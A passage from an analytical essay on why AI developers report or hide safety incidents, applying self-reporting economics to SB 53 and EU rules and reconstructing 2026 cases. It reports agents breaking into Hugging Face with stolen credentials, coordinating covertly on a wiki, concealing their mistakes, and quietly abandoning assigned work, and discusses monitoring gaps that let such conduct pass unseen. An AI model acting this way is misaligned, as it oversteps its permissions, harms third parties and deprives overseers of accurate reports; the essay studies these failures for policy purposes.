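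The agency also has to keep checking firms that don't report, because otherwise *p* would be zero and no firm would pay anything to report. When Kaplow and Shavell extend the model to offences of differing gravity, the best policy is to most often examine people who claim to have done nothing and to leave alone those who admit the worst offences. Handling reports also costs money, so the agency may do better not to ask for reports of minor offences, which is an economic argument for a narrow reporting threshold.

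Arun Malik's 1993 model of self-reporting by polluters leads to a more qualified conclusion. According to *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, a survey of the field by Heyes (2000), the model assumes that pollution depends partly on chance, that the agency measures it imperfectly, and that both audits and punishments are costly. With self-reporting, the agency audits firms less often but punishes them more often, presumably because every firm that admits a violation pays something. Whether society gains depends on the relative costs of audits and punishments, how accurate the measurements are, and how much pollution control society wants.

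In both models, a report is useful mainly because it saves enforcement effort. *Regulation with Direct Benefits of Information Disclosure and Imperfect Monitoring* adds the case where the disclosed information is itself valuable. Incident reports are mostly valuable in this second way, because a warning may prevent the next accident. A regulator therefore has reason to offer larger discounts, or put more effort into obtaining reports, than Kaplow and Shavell's enforcement savings alone would justify.

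California seems to offer the largest possible discount for self-reporting, because its reporting duty carries a fine for failing to report an incident but none for the incident itself. On the simple model, every developer should therefore file. But a report can reveal other violations, such as a failure to follow the company's own published safety framework, and most of what a developer stands to lose by filing is not a fine.

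### The filing rule

Kaplow and Shavell's condition carries over to incident reports if each term covers more than fines. Let *C* be the cost of filing, *q* the chance that somebody discovers the developer's silence, *P* the penalty for it, and *X* the further loss from exposure. The developer files when

*C* < *q*(*P* + *X*).

*C* includes lawyers' time, the regulator's questions and the chance that the news leaks. *X* covers lost customers, lawsuits and harsher laws, but should include only the losses that silence adds. If the victim would have publicised the event anyway, the developer suffers that embarrassment whether or not it files, so *X* should exclude it.

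Suppose that filing would cost a developer $20 million, *q* is 0.1 and *P* is $1 million. These figures are invented, although $1 million is California's maximum fine per violation. The fine adds only $100,000 to the expected cost of silence. Filing pays only if *P* + *X* reaches $200 million, so *X* must be at least $199 million.

The table repeats the calculation for other values, keeping the filing cost at $20 million. It assumes that the authority always imposes the maximum fine, which tends to overstate the deterrent.

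| Penalty for silence | *X* needed if *q* = 0.02 | *X* needed if *q* = 0.1 | *X* needed if *q* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million (California) | $999 million | $199 million | $39 million |
| $10 million (California's bill before the late amendments) | $990 million | $190 million | $30 million |
| $600 million (EU, for a developer with revenue of $20 billion) | $400 million | None | None |

The cut in California's maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million changes little here, because both sums are small compared with the cost of filing. Raising the chance of discovery from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the required *X* by $160 million under either maximum. So in California, a developer with these costs would file mainly out of fear of exposure. The European maximum could be enough by itself to make the developer file, if the law clearly requires a report.

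### When the developer's reading is defensible

The law is often unclear. A developer with a reasonable argument that an event fell below the threshold pays the penalty *P* only if somebody discovers the event (with probability *q*) and a court or regulator then rejects the argument (with probability *g*). This lowers the expected penalty from *qP* to *qgP*. Kaplow and Shavell find the same effect when an examiner sometimes clears a guilty party, so the certain payment must fall in proportion to induce a report.

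Suppose the developer's lawyers put *g* at a quarter. In California the required *X* hardly moves, from $199 million to $199.75 million, because the fine was a weak incentive already. In Europe the effective penalty drops from $600 million to $150 million. With *q* at 0.1, the developer now needs an *X* of $50 million before it files, whereas before it would have filed even with an *X* of zero. *X* probably shrinks as well, since customers and judges tend to be more forgiving of a company that misread an unclear rule than of one that hid an incident. A vague definition therefore weakens the European fine most, so the disputes over unreleased models and "irreversible" disruption directly affect how much that fine encourages reporting.

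Companies can also spend money to lower *g*. Heyes describes a 1989 model by Kambhu in which a firm either cleans up or hires lawyers to reduce the fine it pays. Raising the standard makes lawyers a better investment, and non-compliant firms in the model then pollute more. Heyes also covers a later model by Nowell and Shogren, in which firms that dump waste illegally can contest enforcement. Higher fines may increase dumping in this model because firms fight enforcement harder, whereas making legal disposal cheaper always reduces it. The equivalent of cheaper disposal for incident reports would be a lower *C*, for example through a short form or a promise not to use the report against the company. A larger *P* would lead to some additional reports, but also to some additional legal memos explaining why no report was due.

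Livernois and McKenna (1996), in *Truth or Consequences?*, also find that lower fines can raise compliance when firms must report on themselves. However, the fines they study are for exceeding a pollution limit, and SB 53's reporting duty has no such fine.

### The incentive not to look

A developer can report only the incidents it knows about, so it may prefer not to look for them. In *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, Arlen (1994) studied companies that are liable for their employees' crimes. Monitoring helps a company prevent those crimes, but it can also produce the evidence that convicts the company. Arlen proposes making the fine depend on how hard the company monitored. A frontier developer is in a similar position with its AI agents.

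*Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) describes how the Coors Brewing Company discovered, through a costly internal review, that spilled beer at its Colorado brewery was producing illegal ethanol emissions. Coors disclosed the violation, which the state would never have known about otherwise, and Colorado sought more than $1 million in fines based on that disclosure.

In the paper's model, a firm can't fix a harm until it has investigated, but investigating makes the regulator more likely to learn of the harm too, through documents or employees who talk. In the paper's illustration, the regulator detects a harm 30 percent of the time if the firm has investigated and 15 percent if it hasn't. The dollar figures here are invented. If the harm is $10 million, the regulator sets the fine at $33.3 million, so that the expected fine for a firm that has investigated equals the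 harm. Fixing the problem costs $6 million, so a firm that knew of it would fix it rather than face an expected fine of $10 million. A firm that hasn't investigated expects a fine of only $5 million, which is less than the cost of the fix, so it is better off not investigating even if investigating is free.

The exact remedy is a second, higher fine of $66.7 million for firms that did not investigate, so that both kinds of firm expect to pay $10 million. But regulators rarely know how hard a firm looked. Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest using how a violation came to light as evidence of whether the firm investigated. In their example, 70 percent of the investigating firms that the regulator catches are caught through a revealing internal document, compared with 20 percent of the caught firms that did not investigate. Both kinds of firm expect to pay an amount equal to the harm if the regulator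 charges one and a third times the harm when it finds such a document and eight times the harm when it doesn't. Under this scheme, an AI developer whose own alerts and tickets exposed the incident would pay much less than one whose victim had to explain it.

That runs against the instinct of most prosecutors, who treat a file full of ignored warnings as the worst evidence. It would also invite developers to generate harmless paperwork. Still, California's current rule discourages monitoring more than anything in the model does. The firm in Pfaff and Sanchirico's model can be fined for a harm it never found, whereas a developer owes California no report on an incident it never discovered. Suppose a developer has ten reportable events a year, checks a fifth of its activity, and finds two. At $20 million a filing, checking everything would mean eight more filings and add up to $160 million a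 year on top of the cost of the monitoring. The 20 percent is realistic, since Lemieux and Abouzeid note that OpenAI's monitors covered that share of samples in the runs behind two of its published cases. Their figure doesn't show that the law is the reason, because monitoring takes computing power and staff, and a developer might stop at 20 percent without considering the law.

Developers also have strong reasons to look for incidents. An agent that cheats in training makes a worse product, and one that attacks customers can ruin the company. The economic models imply only that a reporting duty slightly reduces monitoring coverage unless the law rewards or requires monitoring.

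Once an incident has happened, fear of liability can have a similar effect on the investigation. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for an AI insurance market, warns that companies and insurers sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers and bury forensic findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence. It cites evidence of this from cyber insurance. A company that never establishes an event's cause can more easily say in good faith that the event did not meet a threshold that depends on cause.

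More inspection won't necessarily help. In Heyes's 1993 model, firms choose how easy their equipment is to inspect. More frequent inspections push them towards opaque equipment, while more thorough ones push them towards transparent equipment. For an AI developer, opacity could mean keeping logs only briefly or using agents that communicate in ways no monitor reads, so a few deep audits may be better than many quick ones.

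### Heavy fines and defensive filing

Banks have the opposite problem, overreporting. Many countries require them to report transactions that might be money laundering and fine them when they miss one. Takáts (2011), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, shows how excessive fines lead banks to report transactions that are less and less suspicious, until the government gets less information from a larger number of reports. The government uses the reports to choose what to investigate, and it can't follow up on all of them.

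Suppose an agency has the staff to examine 50 reports a year. It receives 50, of which 20 describe something serious, and it finds all 20. The fine for not reporting then rises tenfold, and the agency receives 500 reports, of which 25 are serious. More serious incidents are now reported, but if the agency can't tell which reports are serious without examining them and picks 50 at random, it finds two or three on average.

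The same filing rule applies to a doubtful event, so the developer files when *C* < *q*(*gP* + *X*). If a routine filing costs $50,000, *q* is 0.1, *P* is $600 million and *X* is zero, the developer files whenever it sees more than about one chance in 1,200 that the authority would call the event reportable. If *P* is California's $1 million, it files only when the chance is above one half. Defensive filing is therefore likelier in Europe, and for events that a developer loses little by admitting. A developer could overreport trivial malfunctions and underreport grave ones in the same year. Pfaff and Sanchirico foresaw something similar, that a firm might disclose its milder harms to gain some reprieve and draw attention away from the serious ones. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), a later empirical study of the US environmental agency's discounts for self-disclosure, found that the violations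 firms disclosed were typically minor compared with those the agency found itself.

Pressure on reporters doesn't always add noise, however. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared how reporting changed at Italian banks after on-site inspections with how it changed at other banks. Inspected banks filed more reports, especially when the authority followed up with an intervention, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This may differ from Takáts's finding because an inspection mainly raises *q*, while his warning is about *P*. However, banks also have years of experience in recognising suspicious transfers, whereas AI developers have very little in recognising critical safety incidents.

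### What moves each term for AI developers

Confidentiality lowers *C*, because a developer can report an embarrassing event to California without telling its customers. Leaks remain possible, and the exemption from public records law doesn't obviously stop a court from ordering the developer to hand over its own copy in a lawsuit. Civil liability therefore raises *C*, because a report that classifies the event as a loss of control is useful to anyone the event harmed. It also raises *X*, since a jury may punish a company that kept quiet. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether an identifiable victim could sue.

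Investors also give companies reasons both to disclose and to conceal. A company about to raise money has reason to keep bad news private, but equally good reason to fear that investors who learn of it later will sue. The wish to appear open can make *C* negative, so that a developer files or publishes a report even when nobody would have found out about the incident. OpenAI's published misalignment reports suggest that appearing open has some benefit. But the benefit is greatest for incidents that the company caught itself and has already fixed, so voluntary reports may favour incidents that reflect well on the company.

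*q* depends mostly on who else knows. Kaplow and Shavell distinguish cases where an authority knows a harm occurred and must find out who did it from cases where it must first discover that anything happened. An intrusion into another company is the first kind of case, and a model deceiving its monitors during internal use is the second. Staff who may speak out raise *q* in both. If 30 employees know of an event and each has an independent 1 percent chance of telling an outsider, *q* is about 26 percent from that source alone, and the *X* needed in the California example falls from $199 million to about $76 million. In reality the chances aren't independent, because colleagues influence each other. A company can reduce *q* by telling fewer people, but this also makes it less likely that anyone who knows the law hears of the event.

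A developer's incentive to report depends on what its rivals do. If a rival finds the same flaw and reports it, the regulator may ask other developers about it. Being the only company to file may also make a developer look careless. Suppose silence has an expected cost of $20 million, and filing costs $30 million if rivals stay silent but $10 million if they file too. Then a developer does best to copy its rivals, so universal filing and universal silence are both stable. California's anonymised summaries make filing alone less damaging because the public can't see who filed, but they also keep a silent developer from standing out.

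### Predictions that need data

Most models of self-reporting assume many small firms, but there are only a few frontier developers. *Self-reporting and Market Structure* (Rablen and Samuel, 2021) models self-reporting among a handful of large producers. The regulator in the model sets the discount for self-reporting correctly, so every firm reports its harms, but firms' effort to prevent harm can vary. If an audit costs the same for a large firm as for a small one, self-reporting lowers prevention in concentrated markets and raises it in competitive ones. If audit costs grow with the size of the firm, the result reverses. Auditing an AI developer involves both kinds of cost, because logs grow with the developer's activity while specialists cost much the same for any developer. The model therefore doesn't yet predict whether self-reporting would raise or lower prevention in AI.

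The effect of seriousness is just as uncertain. A worse incident is more damaging to admit, which discourages reporting, but it is also harder to hide and more damaging to have hidden. We can't tell which of these incentives grows faster with seriousness without observing some incidents that developers didn't report. The effect of fines is uncertain too. Kaplow and Shavell's model implies that a higher penalty for silence brings more reports, while Kambhu's implies that it partly leads to legal argument instead, and Takáts's that the extra reports may be of little use. Each model could be right about a different kind of event.

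A regulator also cannot estimate *q* from its own files. Heyes warns that environmental agencies almost always label a source "compliant" unless someone has shown that it isn't. He cites a 1979 estimate by the General Accounting Office, the US federal audit agency, that only 3 percent of the sources officially listed as fully compliant with air pollution limits actually were.

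## How the incidents of 2026 came to light

The incidents of 2026 provide some direct evidence of how an event becomes public when its developer stays silent. For about half a dozen cases, it is possible to reconstruct when the event happened, who noticed it and who first told the public. In most of them, someone other than the developer first disclosed what its models had done.

### Early signs of the Hugging Face intrusion

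OpenAI saw part of the problem eight weeks before it knew that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Around 26 May, a team there noticed an agent using an internal software server as a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission, according to OpenAI's technical report. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. The staff who responded traced the activity to a hacking evaluation and recognised the message board, but advised that the run did not have to stop. When heavy agent traffic brought the server down on 4 July, the people leading the response did not know about the message board. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by 11 July the agents were inside Hugging Face's production systems.

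Lemieux and Abouzeid report that Hugging Face's security system also detected the attack but failed to treat the signals as critical. On 16 July the company announced the break-in without knowing whose model was behind it. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI to agents that were attacking its internal systems, and on 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials and had found an OpenAI server name in its own investigation. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

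This sequence only partly supports California's allegation that OpenAI learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. OpenAI's own alert had already shown that agents were loose inside the company. Information from Hugging Face then confirmed that the agents had also attacked someone outside it. OpenAI's staff found the credentials themselves and might have made the connection anyway, but Hugging Face had by then investigated the break-in and could recognise the credentials.

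California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from the date a developer discovers an incident. OpenAI discovered the break-in on 20 July, so a report would have been due by 4 August. But the company had known since late May that agents were reaching the internet without permission. If that event had been reportable on its own, the deadline would have passed around 10 June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. Developers therefore decide what they discovered and when, as well as whether it qualifies as a reportable incident.

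The list of affected parties kept growing after the announcement. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) named only Hugging Face. A week later it added four accounts on four other services that agents had used during the attack, and a few more accessed in other evaluations. The technical report of 26 August describes two earlier occasions, on 13 and 26 May, when agents used strangers' Hugging Face credentials. By late September, Lemieux and Abouzeid note, OpenAI was notifying "dozens of third parties" and expected its review of the logs to take months. An honest report filed on 21 July and never updated would have omitted all of these later additions.

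### Cases that outsiders found

OpenAI's agents posted on DseWiki, the dormant German wiki, for weeks without any public sign that OpenAI was involved. The Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color reports that four security researchers counted 14,666 edits on 4,584 pages by 3,103 agents between 11 May and 2 July. A moderator noticed the activity on 2 June and removed it as spam, according to a timeline by the programmer Willison. The agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June, then stopped on 22 June, apart from a last burst at the start of July.

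The sudden stop in the agents' activity is the main public evidence that OpenAI knew about it. The stop followed visits to the site by people or entities linked to OpenAI web addresses, according to Nolan (2026), *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*. The researchers concluded that staff had probably found the agents and shut them down. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but did not say when it had learned of the agents' use of the wiki. It confirmed the incident only after Reuters published the story in early September, about ten weeks after the main activity stopped.

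Volunteers then started looking and kept finding more sites where agents had gathered, as Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports. The traces had been public for months, and the main change was that people now knew what to search for. Outsiders are therefore more likely to discover an incident if they have recently heard of a similar one.

Ruby Central, which runs the RubyGems registry of Ruby software, noticed an attack as it happened. From 12 May it stopped accepting new accounts for four days, and it took down over 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches*. The link to OpenAI became public only on 11 September, when independent researchers published their findings, so for four months nobody outside OpenAI could publicly class the attack as an AI incident. OpenAI then confirmed that its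 agents had used the registry, but said they had done so only for harmless tasks and to gather public information. It could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw, so it isn't clear how many of the malicious files came from them.

Transluce, an independent research laboratory, found more cases in the records of urlquery.net, a public service that scans web addresses. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid's summary of its findings, on three occasions between 25 May and 21 June, agents doing ordinary data-gathering tasks probed data providers' websites for weaknesses after normal requests failed. The targets were a university's digital library, the statistics site Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government agency. None of the attacks worked, although in the Australian case the agent fetched the public file it wanted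 from one of the agency's test servers. Transluce links two of the three episodes to OpenAI's agents based on their shared targets, tactics and timing.

Transluce's records also contain the same pattern of escalation on 6 March, and possibly related activity from November 2025. Previously, the earliest known agent activity was from May, so the record now starts two months earlier, and perhaps six. Even earlier activity could still be found, because one scanning service's records can include only agents that used it.

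### Cases that developers and testers found

Anthropic found three intrusions by reviewing old evaluation runs and announced them on 30 July. A later review found a fourth incident that the first had missed, and Anthropic covered it in an assessment on 9 September. The first review therefore found at most 75 percent of the incidents.

The UK's AI Security Institute had the fastest detection in the record. Its monitoring picked up unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour, according to OpenAI's account of outside evaluations. But the tests had been running since 25 July, so some of the agents' actions may have gone unnoticed for up to three days. The institute published its own report on 4 August. OpenAI learned of another incident, which happened during hacking exercises, only when Irregular, a contractor that tests its models, reported it on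 29 July.

Far less is public about when Meta and Moonshot AI noticed the similar cases that they have disclosed.

### What the authorities heard

European Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about their incidents before going public, according to TVN24's *OpenAI i Anthropic muszą złożyć wyjaśnienia. UE reaguje na incydenty z AI*. OpenAI linked its incident to Hugging Face on 20 July and announced it the next day, so it must have told the Commission within about a day of making the link.

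It is harder to establish which formal reports OpenAI filed. On 7 September, while the press was asking about the wiki, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission was fully aware of "the incident" and had received an incident report from OpenAI, but he would not say when. Nolan and several other journalists took this to mean a report about the wiki. On 18 September, however, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* stated that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face hack but not the wiki. A Commission spokesperson also told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on RubyGems, although the AI Office knew of the case and was in contact with the company.

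The two accounts are compatible if Regnier was referring to the Hugging Face report. His quoted words do not name the incident, so the Commission could have confirmed "an incident report" without having received one on the wiki. However, he had just been speaking about the wiki, which suggests he meant a report on that. Euractiv's statement on the wiki is also more weakly sourced than its statement on RubyGems. It attributes the RubyGems statement to the Commission, but for the wiki it links only to its own article from earlier that month, which may have come out before OpenAI filed anything.

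The evidence best supports the conclusion that OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident, had not formally reported the RubyGems incident by 18 September, and may or may not have reported the wiki incident. It is therefore also uncertain whether OpenAI ever changed its mind about the wiki incident. If it filed no report, it may have read the duty narrowly throughout, as Euractiv suggests. The AI Office received reports on one or two of these three incidents. That would be a reporting rate of one third or two thirds if all three were reportable, which is doubtful, and it excludes any incidents that nobody has found.

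Even less is known about reporting in California. Neither Cal OES nor any developer appears to have said publicly whether an SB 53 report exists for any of these cases. The Cal OES deputy director's view that the Hugging Face hack fell short of the threshold suggests that the agency did not expect a report, but OpenAI may still have filed one. California's November lawsuit against OpenAI doesn't settle the question, because it is based on public nuisance and unfair business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A claim that OpenAI had failed to report would probably have made the company's filings public.

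After the Hugging Face attack, Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of similar cases, and Ryan says the company refused to answer. On 9 September, US Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked for a list of all incidents in which OpenAI's agents had escaped containment and of every website the agents had used to coordinate. His letter cites an OpenAI employee who told Time magazine that inside the company "related incidents have been happening for a while". Companies face no penalty for answering such letters incompletely, so the letters are a poor substitute for a reporting duty.

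The table brings the dates together.

| Case | When it happened | When the developer noticed | Who made it public first | What authorities heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion (OpenAI) | 10–13 July, with related signs from late May | 19–20 July | Hugging Face on 16 July; OpenAI named its own models on 21 July | Hugging Face told law enforcement; OpenAI told the Commission before its announcement and also reported the hack to the AI Office |
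| DseWiki (OpenAI) | 11 May to 2 July | Probably by 22 June | Reuters and outside researchers, early September | Unclear whether OpenAI filed a report |
| RubyGems (OpenAI) | May | Unknown | Outside researchers, 11 September | No formal report to the AI Office by 18 September |
| Probes of data providers (two of three linked to OpenAI) | 25 May to 21 June | Unknown | Transluce | No known report |
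| Four intrusions during hacking tests (Anthropic) | Before 30 July | In a review after the Hugging Face attack; the fourth in a later review | Anthropic, 30 July for three and by 9 September for the fourth | Anthropic told the Commission about the first three before 30 July |
| AI Security Institute's tests (Anthropic and OpenAI models) | 25–28 July | The institute noticed on 28 July | The institute, 4 August | The institute is itself part of government |

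The developer was the first to say publicly that its models were responsible in only two of the six cases. The public learned whose models were involved 11 days after the Hugging Face intrusion began and ten days after the institute's tests began, but this took about four months for the wiki and RubyGems. Hugging Face had security staff investigating the break-in, and the institute was monitoring its own tests, whereas the wiki had a volunteer moderator deleting what looked like spam. Four cases are too few to prove a rule, but they fit the economists' assumption that exposure depends on who else knows and has reason to investigate.

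### What the developers' own checks missed

In one of the two published cases where OpenAI's monitors covered 20 percent of samples, models wrote themselves instructions to conceal their mistakes. A monitor caught this after six weeks, according to Lemieux and Abouzeid.

The effect of 20 percent coverage depends on how often the behaviour recurs. If the company picks the samples it checks at random, its chance of catching misbehaviour that occurs in a single sample is at most one in five. If the misbehaviour occurs in ten samples, the chance that at least one of them is checked is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. Partial monitoring is therefore fairly good at finding recurring misbehaviour but will usually miss a one-off event. As the six weeks suggest, it also finds recurring misbehaviour late, when the model may already have misbehaved many times.

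OpenAI had been monitoring the written reasoning of its models in many training runs and in a large majority of its internal coding work, but not in the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. High overall coverage can hide a gap where the risk is greatest. OpenAI says that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate probably overstates how well the system works, because the company had used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour. They may do worse on a different kind of incident.

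OpenAI now requires this monitoring in all training and evaluation runs where models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. But Nolan reports that OpenAI's own tests of its newer model, Astra, found a substantial decline in how much the model's written reasoning reveals about possible misbehaviour, so the company could check every run and still miss more incidents than it did before.

Other companies' checks had gaps too. Anthropic's monitoring does not cover all internal use of its models, according to Lemieux and Abouzeid. In one internal experiment, several Claude agents quietly stopped doing part of their assigned work after reading another agent's objections in a shared notebook. The usual metrics looked normal, and staff took three days to notice. After the attack on Hugging Face, the company's first automated scan found only a quarter of the secrets that it later recovered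 by retracing the attacker's steps. The company already knew about the attack, which should have made its effects easier to find than those of an unknown one.

Better monitoring would not have closed every gap. On 27 June the alert worked and the responders understood much of what was happening, but the evaluation continued. The failure came after detection, in recognising how serious the activity was and passing the information upwards. OpenAI has since told responders to pause any activity behind its most severe alerts if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That rule may stop an attack sooner, but someone would still have to tell the people who decide whether the event is reportable.

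### A test with a denominator

Unlike the others, the AI Security Institute's report includes the runs in which nothing went wrong. Agents took an unsanctioned action in ten of 122 runs, or 8.2 percent. If the runs were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 4.5 to 14 percent. The institute said that the agents' attempts were unsuccessful and that it knew of no real-world harm (quoted in Willison, 2026).

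Knowing the number of runs also lets readers compare models. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions in 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two in 35. The other 44 runs produced none. From a list of the 19 actions alone, readers could not have told whether a model misbehaved often or the institute had just tested it often.

Anthropic's review found four incidents in more than 140,000 runs, a rate of less than one in 35,000 and thousands of times lower than the institute's. Differences between models explain little of this gap, since Mythos 5 appears in both sets. The main difference is in how much opportunity the models had to cause harm. The institute gave its agents internet access on purpose, whereas Anthropic's models reached real systems only because a partner had misconfigured the test environment. When Anthropic recreated the situation, Mythos 5 acted harmfully in about 80 percent of runs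 and newer models in about 30 percent, according to Lemieux and Abouzeid.

A count of all runs is therefore a poor denominator if most runs gave the model no chance to do harm. The institute's 8.2 percent rate doesn't apply to ordinary use either. The institute measured it in one kind of test on two hacking challenges. It had switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking, and it warned that these conditions did not reflect how the public uses the models.

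### Evidence of candour

The companies were more open than self-interest alone would predict. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their incidents before the public knew of their role. As far as is known, nobody ordered Anthropic to review its old evaluation runs, and the three intrusions it found might otherwise have stayed unknown. It then published a fourth, which showed that its first review had been incomplete, and revised its explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, partly because the models had stated that they were in a simulation. In September it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief.

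OpenAI also published facts that reflected badly on it, including the late-May warning and the decision not to stop the run on 27 June. The blogger thezvi, in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, calls the episode a colossal failure of supervision but gives the company some credit for disclosing its role quickly once it knew.

OpenAI set limits on this openness. It let two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, study the agents' behaviour. They worked at OpenAI for six days without payment from the company and focused mostly on the period from 7 to 13 July. Their scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems and the company's handling of the investigation. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan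 that such groups depend on the company's goodwill for continued access.

OpenAI wrote in its update of 28 July that it had found no other activity as severe or as large as the Hugging Face attack. Evidence suggests that staff had learned of the wiki in June. The statement could still have been accurate, because nobody has shown a comparable break-in there, but readers could hardly have guessed from it that thousands of agents had taken over part of somebody else's website. The wiki stayed out of the public record for about five more weeks.

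Openness also seems to depend on the kind of incident. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack within a day of discovering its own connection to it, when Hugging Face already had evidence that pointed to OpenAI. It did not disclose the wiki incident, which nobody outside the company was asking about yet. The filing rule predicts this difference, but a company that disclosed only serious incidents would have done the same, because the two cases also differ in severity.

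### Events that nobody recorded

Criminologists call crimes that never enter official records the "dark figure". Lemieux and Abouzeid argue that AI incidents have a dark figure too, and that it is built into how incidents are recorded. The company that runs an agent also controls the logs, the labels and the timing of disclosure. An event enters the public record only if somebody observes it and somebody discloses it. Lemieux and Abouzeid treat OpenAI's partial monitoring, Anthropic's missed incident and Transluce's earlier dates as signs that the known record is an undercount.

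Each of the three figures is an undercount, but they don't all measure the same thing. An unmonitored 80 percent of training samples may contain a great deal of cheating but very few events that any law would require a developer to report. Serious events are also more likely to have a victim who notices. The missing share of reportable events could therefore be much smaller than the missing share of misbehaviour. This applies only to events that affect people outside the company, because a model that deceives its developer during internal use leaves no outside victim to notice.

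Lemieux and Abouzeid collected 18 incidents from February to September 2026 and list them in a 16-row table. For ten of the rows, the only source is the developer, in one case alongside press coverage of the developer's disclosure. Most of these incidents happened in training or inside the company, such as the concealed mistakes and an agent deleting other jobs. The cases that outsiders found involved public websites or other organisations' systems.

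Outside of simulations and experiments, every incident in the table attributed to a named developer belongs to OpenAI or Anthropic. Google appears only because one of its Gemini models took part in a simulated scenario, and Meta is not named at all. OpenAI and Anthropic have published detailed reports on themselves and drawn the attention of outside researchers. Companies that do neither will look safer in any list compiled this way, whether or not their models behave better.

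The cases show gaps at several steps: monitors did not run, alerts did not lead to action, scans missed incidents, and a company kept a known event to itself. They don't show how many events are missing. Outsiders uncovered three of the cases in the table (the wiki, RubyGems and the probes of data providers). That would imply about six such events in total if outsiders find half of them, and about 150 if they find one in 50. Nobody has measured what share outsiders find, so the known cases can't tell us which estimate is closer.

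Outsiders have almost no chance of discovering events that stay inside a company, so the number of these events cannot be estimated by scaling up the number of outside discoveries. The best available figure for OpenAI is its own count of more than 80 occasions on which it lost control of agents during testing, which is several times the number of OpenAI cases whose details are public. The two counts may define a case differently, and perhaps few of the 80 were reportable, but only OpenAI has the records needed to check.

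## What regulators can see without a report

California learned of OpenAI's count of more than 80 losses of control because OpenAI gave it to the Attorney General's Office. To find an unreported event, a regulator needs either an informant or the power to examine the developer's records. California's SB 53 relies mostly on informants. The European Commission has been able to demand records since 2 August 2026, and it sent its first requests about three weeks later.

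### California's public form

Members of the public can confidentially report a critical safety incident through the Cal OES portal. This lets the state learn of incidents that a developer doesn't report, but the form is easier for the developer's employees to complete than for outsiders. It must include questions about why the event qualifies and whether it arose from internal use of a model, and outsiders rarely know either answer. When Hugging Face announced its break-in on 16 July, it could not have said whose model was responsible. OpenAI identified itself five days later, and by then Cal OES could learn about the incident from the news.

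Cal OES may ignore public reports, but any it reviews could affect the official count. Its yearly summary covers the incidents it has reviewed, and SB 53 does not limit these to incidents that developers filed. Cal OES would have to judge a public report mostly on what the person reporting knew, because SB 53 gives it no power to inspect or audit a developer or make it answer questions.

A developer that files a report must explain why the event qualifies, but one that decides against filing doesn't have to write anything down. The only record-keeping rule in SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, requires developers that redact their published safety documents to keep the full versions for five years. It doesn't cover a memo in which a developer's lawyers conclude that an escape was not reportable. A careless company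 that keeps no such memos still complies with the law, and it would have less to hand over in a later state investigation than a careful company that keeps them.

### Whistleblowers

SB 53 protects "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may take their concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the authority to investigate. Cal OES, the agency that receives incident reports, is not on the list.

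Covered employees need only reasonable cause to believe that the developer broke the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. This makes the provision useful against narrow readings of the reporting threshold. A safety researcher who reasonably believes that the company's lawyers misread the deception clause can tell the Attorney General without first proving that they did. If the company punishes the researcher and the researcher shows that the disclosure contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway.

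The definition leaves out many people who are likely to see an incident first. Customer support staff are probably not responsible for critical safety incidents, and neither is the engineer who logs an agent's use of a stolen password as a permissions bug. Contractors lost their protection in the late amendments, although the people who test a model often work for another company. For example, Irregular, an outside firm, told OpenAI about an incident during hacking exercises in July. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises the amendments for narrowing eligibility and weakening safeguards.

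SB 53 leaves California's general whistleblower law in place and expressly preserves the right of employees who are not covered to report violations of the new rules. An infrastructure engineer who thinks the company should have filed a report therefore has some protection, so "illusion" is too strong in that respect. But the engineer has to know that a report was due, and SB 53 requires developers to notify only covered employees of their rights.

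Large developers must also run an internal channel that covered employees can use anonymously. They must give each person who uses it monthly updates and share the disclosures with officers and directors at least quarterly. These complaints can stay inside the company, but more senior people learn of them and might tell someone outside.

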